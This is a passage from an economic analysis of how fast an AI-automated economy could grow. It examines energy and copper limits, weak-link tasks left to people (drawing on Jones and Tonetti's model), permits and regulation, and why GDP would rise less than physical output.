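Nobody has built such a system. Its solar cells aren't in mass production, one of its battery materials has run for only hundreds of hours, and Claude helped to design it. The calculation suggests that physics allows a lot of improvement, but it is weak evidence of what industry could build in the first few years. Free energy would not remove the other limits. In the faster version of Binder's economy, which leaves out offices and other things that only people need, free energy raises the maximum rate from 1.15 to about 1.5.

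### A hundred times as much energy

Looking much further ahead, MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people use energy at about 0.01% of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. A hundredfold increase would therefore equal 1% of that sunlight, the amount that falls on less than 2% of the oceans. They give the same share for deserts, but deserts cover only about a tenth of the planet, so the correct share would be closer to 10%.

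Real panels would also need much more space, because they turn only part of the sunlight into electricity. Binder assumes that a square metre of panel in a sunny place receives 200 watts of sunlight on average and delivers 40 watts of electricity. At that rate, covering all land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times present energy use.

To check whether there is enough copper, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 2% of the ocean's area by 500 watts per square metre, which gives 3.6 billion megawatts of solar power. At 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, that requires 20 billion tonnes. They count about 6.6 billion tonnes in known and estimated resources, less than a third of the requirement. That total is about a billion tonnes too high, because they add reserves to discovered resources, which already include reserves.

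The 500 watts is the sunlight hitting the panels, not their generating capacity. Supplying a hundred times today's 18 terawatts would take 9 billion megawatts of capacity and about 50 billion tonnes of copper, if panels average a fifth of their rated output. But if a unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, the copper needed falls to about 17 billion tonnes. The original estimate of 20 billion tonnes is therefore reasonable for doing a hundred times as much useful work, despite the error in its calculation.

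MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest getting the rest from ordinary rock, which contains about 0.006% copper. They calculate that the Earth's continental crust holds 132 trillion tonnes of copper and conclude that 15% of it would be enough. But the 20 billion tonnes needed is about 0.015% of 132 trillion. They also underestimate the crust's mass by a factor of ten when converting kilograms to tonnes, so the correct share is nearer 0.0015%.

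The plan is harder than the corrected share suggests, because the rock's copper content is far below the mineralogical barrier. Each tonne of copper would take nearly 17,000 tonnes of rock, compared with 200 today. Producing copper now takes about 37 megajoules of energy per kilogram. If ordinary rock required a hundred times as much, producing the 5.5 tonnes of copper in a megawatt of panels would use about three years of the panels' output. If it required a thousand times as much, it would use more than thirty years of output. Some of the 37 megajoules is fuel that electricity could replace more efficiently, so these times might be shorter. Still, an energy system that needs three years of its output to produce its copper can't grow faster than about 0.3 a year.

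Using less copper looks much more promising. Binder's thin-film system would need about 1.6 billion tonnes of copper to supply a hundred times today's energy, which is well within estimated resources, and aluminium could replace some of it. But by the time the system supplied 100 terawatts, it would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium.

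### Which limits arrive within ten years

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* points out that the time it takes to reach a fixed limit is inversely proportional to the growth rate. The paper considers a rise in electricity growth from 3% to 15% a year. A hundredfold increase would take about 156 years at 3% and 33 years at 15%, and an industrial explosion would be much faster.

The table gives estimated dates for two versions of Binder's transition, both with a half-year construction lag and plants running 24 hours a day. People save everything above today's consumption in the faster version and 30% of GDP in the slower one. Dates after the economy has quadrupled are rough extensions of his results, and they ignore the slowdown from costlier energy and ores.

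| Limit | Size of economy | Years, faster version | Years, slower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil becomes scarce | 2–3 times | 4–5 | 5–7 |
| Copper mines need twice the capital per tonne | 5 times | 6–7 | 9–10 |
| Natural gas nears its limit | 8–10 times | 7–8 | 11–13 |
| Estimated copper resources run out | About 8 times | 7–8 | 11–12 |
| Solar panels of present design use up all copper | About 30 times | 10 | 17 |
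| Energy use reaches 100 times today's | 100 times | 12 | 22 |

Only oil is likely to become a problem during the first doubling. Builders would have to start replacing it almost immediately, when machinery and construction workers were already scarce, so the economy would grow at the slower pace of an electrified one for most of the decade. This slower growth would delay the later limits.

Copper could also run short for a time, even with plenty left underground. New mines commonly take more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and much of that time is spent on exploration and permits. Unless AI and governments can shorten those steps, the first doubling would depend on existing mines, on projects already under way and on how quickly manufacturers can switch from copper to aluminium.

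## Tasks that machines cannot take over, and what GDP would record

Nearly all the growth rates given so far assume full automation. If machines could do most tasks but not all, the tasks left to people might hold back the rest. A car plant with ten times as many robots makes no more cars if only people can test the brakes and no extra people are available.

Economists call such tasks weak links or bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

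### When people keep one task in twenty

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each doing one of 100 tasks, and production needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Machines take over 95 of the tasks and people keep five. If the 95 displaced workers can learn the remaining five tasks, 20 people will do each one instead of one, and output can rise 20-fold as machines are added. Beyond that point, more machines add nothing. If the displaced workers can't learn those tasks, output can't rise at all.

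Proportions are rarely completely fixed, so it is worth repeating the example with a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 0.3, the formula is:

1/Y^2.33 = 0.95/M^2.33 + 0.05/H^2.33

Y is output, M is the amount of work done on each machine task, and H is the amount done on each human task. All three equal 1 at the start. The exponent is (1 − 0.3)/0.3. The table shows how many times larger output becomes as machine work increases.

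| Machine work per task | Fixed proportions, workers switch | Elasticity of 0.3, workers switch | Elasticity of 0.3, workers can't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 times | 20 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 20 | 62 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |

In the last column, people do no more of the five tasks than before, and extra capital soon adds little to output. Going from 5 times as much machine work to 20 times raises output by only about a sixth. When workers can switch tasks, the limit on the rise in output is at least 20-fold, just enough for a century's growth, which is 19-fold.

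That margin depends on people keeping 5% of the work. With fixed proportions, output could rise 100-fold if they kept 1%, but only tenfold if they kept 10%. Once output reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the workforce grows or people get better at their remaining tasks.

### How fast machines have taken over tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same kind of formula to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. They treat production as a fixed set of tasks and assume that firms give each one to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Official statistics cover output, wages and capital, but not the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at various dates.

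For private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. Jones and Tonetti then calculate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs.

They also estimate that if machines had kept improving at that pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in TFP between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become so productive at the third of tasks they already did that this work would have cost almost nothing, so further improvements would have saved almost nothing.

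The 87% is uncertain because it assumes an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. At 0.1, the loss falls to 57%. At 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti used in their January version, it rises to 134%, which would mean all other sources of productivity had been shrinking. The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger concern. If automation was actually half as fast as they imply, the machines' advantage over people in the March version drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper doesn't report how much growth would be lost in that case.

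The evidence for a low elasticity is better. Jones and Tonetti point out that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

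Office and other thinking work now accounts for about a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited AI doing all of this work for free would raise GDP by less than a fifth. But their calculation leaves the other tasks with the same workers as before. If everybody who lost an office job moved into the remaining human work, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%.

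### Why their forecast is so slow

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Growth speeds up, but very slowly if automation follows its historical pattern. In the January version, output per person is 4% higher by 2040 than under steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

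Jones and Tonetti model one case in which people keep a few per cent of tasks forever and another in which machines eventually do them all. The paths are indistinguishable for 75 years because, at the historical pace of automation, the economy is still a long way from automating its last few tasks.

The forecast depends above all on the pace of automation. In this model, when capital's share of income is steady, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of output per worker. Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula, with σ at 0.3, to faster rates of automation than Jones and Tonetti consider.

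| Human tasks automated each year | Growth per year from automation | Years for the human share to fall from 19% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business since 1950) | 2.4% | 173 |
| 4% (about the rate in the computer industry) | 5.7% | 74 |
| 10% | 14% | 29 |
| 20% | 29% | 15 |

Growth of around 30% a year would therefore require machines to take over human tasks about twelve times as fast as they have since 1950. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry. Growth is much faster than in their main scenario, approaching 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless humans must keep doing some essential tasks. Smaller changes also have large effects. In the January version, a single 25% increase in research productivity raises the gain by 2040 from 4% to 22%.

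The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that the historical pace of automation is a poor guide to how fast AI will automate tasks. Past machines each did one job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. The post forecasts that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030 and that economic growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

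The point about the data is good. The date for robots is much more speculative, because it assumes that rapid progress in computer tasks will extend to physical ones. Bayesian Investor cites two papers on robot dexterity, but robots that handle objects skilfully in a laboratory may still be unreliable on a building site.

Two other assumptions slow the forecast growth. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of GDP, so high returns don't attract more saving. They also assume that firms automate a task as soon as machines become as cheap as people, so the switch itself doesn't cut costs and the gains come later, as machines improve. Robots that paid for themselves in six weeks would violate this assumption, because firms would cut their costs a great deal immediately.

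Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Someone who expects machines to do so within ten years can accept his model and still expect explosive growth.

### Whether industry needs the tasks that stay human

Binder replies instead that an economy growing as fast as it can makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and that excavators, cranes and robotic arms do this work. How fast it can grow therefore doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. People might keep all those jobs while the number of factories doubled every year or two.

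This argument is persuasive for most of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti give as examples of work likely to stay human for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport or caring for a confused patient at night. Making a machine tool requires none of these. But their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, which is closer to the work that new and converted factories need.

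Binder accepts that a few industrial tasks might also resist automation, but argues that they would matter less than people think. If one task in 20 could not be automated, displaced workers could take it over, which would let production grow 20-fold. He expects that by then somebody will probably have found a way to automate the rest.

More workers may be available than the example implies. If the industries that build and supply physical capital employ a fifth of all workers, and everyone else could join them, those industries could expand 100-fold before they ran out of people. The real limit would be lower, because consumers would want to keep some of their nurses and teachers.

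The rest of Binder's reply depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. In the extensions of his transition results used for raw materials, the economy reaches 20 times its present size after about nine years in the faster version and fifteen in the slower one. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the limit would rise from 20-fold to about 23-fold in nine years. At 20% a year, it would rise to about 120-fold. Binder's confidence about the last tasks therefore implies a prediction about this rate, which also drives Jones and Tonetti's forecast. The input-output tables contain no evidence about it.

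The time needed to retrain workers could limit output sooner. A former accountant might learn to install cables in a few months, but learning to repair a lithography machine takes much longer. Until displaced workers had the right skills, the economy would be closer to the last column of the first table, where output can't rise even fourfold.

### Maintenance, supervision, land and permits

Maintenance is probably the hardest case for Binder's argument, because every factory, mine and power station needs it and it is difficult to automate. Faults vary and often occur in awkward places. The Samsung engineer who wrote about chip factories described them as almost fully automated apart from maintenance. If each $5 million of buildings and equipment needed one maintenance worker, the entire American workforce of 180 million could maintain about $900 trillion, roughly 13 times the country's capital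 in 2019. Engineers could raise this limit by designing machines that robots can service, or by replacing broken parts instead of repairing them, but the first generation of factories would include a lot of equipment designed for human mechanics.

Supervision is easier to spread across many machines. One person can watch over 20 machines or 2,000, depending on how often they go wrong and how much harm a mistake could do. Even a law requiring one human supervisor for every 20 machine workers would let 180 million Americans oversee 3.6 billion machine workers, 20 times the present workforce. Requiring people to check each decision would be far more restrictive, because machines could make decisions much faster than people could read them.

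Land can't be manufactured, but there seems to be enough for the first decade. Energy production would probably need the most land. On Binder's figures for solar panels, supplying 20 times today's energy would take about 6% of the world's land. Getting permission to use the land is more likely to be difficult, because landowners and neighbours can refuse and courts can take years to settle disputes.

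A permit can slow growth in several ways. If the only problem is a three-year wait, firms can apply three years early. The wait slows growth less than a three-year construction lag would, because no machines stand idle during it. But firms would have to plan for a much larger economy, as they would with chip factories that are slow to build, and few would do so before they were sure that full automation was coming.

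A cap on approvals slows growth much more than a waiting period does. Suppose a regulator allows new power stations each year equal to 10% of today's capacity, and no old ones close. Electricity supply then takes ten years to double and another ten to reach three times its present level, however many robots are available to build more. AI could process the paperwork faster, but that wouldn't raise the cap.

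Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion without preventing it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States and China both refused to allow them, the enormous profits would tempt some other country to do so.

That is a good argument against relying on one country's rules, but the delay could be long. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, a permissive country with 1% of world GDP would be nearly eight years behind a worldwide effort. It would also need chips and specialised machines that only a few countries make, and those countries could refuse to sell them. Binder mentions that governments would have to block such imports, and for the most advanced chipmaking equipment they would need only a few suppliers to cooperate.

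### Why GDP would rise less than physical output

If factories multiplied while people kept providing most services, statisticians would struggle to measure how much the economy had grown. Suppose people spend $50 a year on manufactured goods and $50 on services that only humans provide. Automated factories then make 20 times as many goods, while the quantity of services stays the same.

Goods would become very cheap compared with services. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the relative price of goods falls to 1/400 of its old level. People buy 20 times as many goods, but the share of their spending that goes on goods falls from 50% to about 5%.

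This is an extreme form of cost disease, the tendency for services with slow productivity growth to become more expensive relative to other things. Samuel Hammond, in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and childcare take up more of household budgets. He argues that this can happen even when the work is easy to automate. Machines can already pour coffee, but a barista in Washington, DC, earned $17.47 an hour plus tips when he wrote, because customers with high incomes were willing to pay for a human to serve them.

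The growth of the economy in this example depends on which prices statisticians use:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Number of goods | 20 times |
| Output at the old prices | 10.5 times |
| GDP with prices updated continually | 1.9 times |
| Output at the new prices | 1.05 times |

The United States and many other countries update the prices every year, so they would officially record close to a 1.9-fold increase. Real GDP in the example cannot more than double, however many goods the factories make. The world could produce 19 times as many physical goods, and GDP would still grow by far less than a century's worth of economic growth.

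The example assumes that people consume everything. If half of all spending went to new machines throughout, and those machines also became 20 times as plentiful, real GDP would rise about sixfold instead of 1.9-fold. GDP would therefore follow physical output more closely while owners were reinvesting heavily than after they turned to consumption.

Binder avoids the problem by forecasting physical output without converting it into GDP. He argues that military power, jobs and material abundance all depend on how much gets built. Physical output is a reasonable measure for a question about factories, but a poor measure of how well off people are. A household with 20 times as many possessions and the same access to nurses and teachers is richer, but probably not 20 times richer.

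Binder's disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore partly about what they are measuring. GDP could grow slowly while the output of steel, electricity and robots grows very fast. But they also disagree about automation. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, people still do essential tasks inside factories as well as outside them, so physical output would grow slowly too.

### Stating capital needs in today's GDP

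The $8,500 trillion of capital needed for a century of output is 67 times 2026 GDP. That is a very large quantity of machines, but nobody would ever pay that price for them. In the example with goods and services, machines worth $1,000 at the old prices would cost ten times the economy's original GDP. At the new prices, they would cost only about 5% of GDP, though making them would still take a full year's output from every factory.

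Neither percentage shows whether the economy could build the machines. To judge that, their cost should be compared with the output of the industries that make capital goods, because people who cut hair or cook restaurant meals can't quickly switch to making turbines. Doubling the world's capital, for example, would take 3.5 years of GDP but nearly 14 years of investment at the present rate.

Estimates in today's dollars will also likely be too low for the early years if physical goods become more expensive at first, as Binder expects. They would likely be far too high once automated factories were producing in large numbers.

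The same problem affects the estimate that research equipment could cost 110–200% of 2026 GDP by the end of the decade. After an industrial explosion, that much equipment might be a small part of total spending. Without one, laboratories would have to buy it from an industry not much larger than today's, at prices not much lower.
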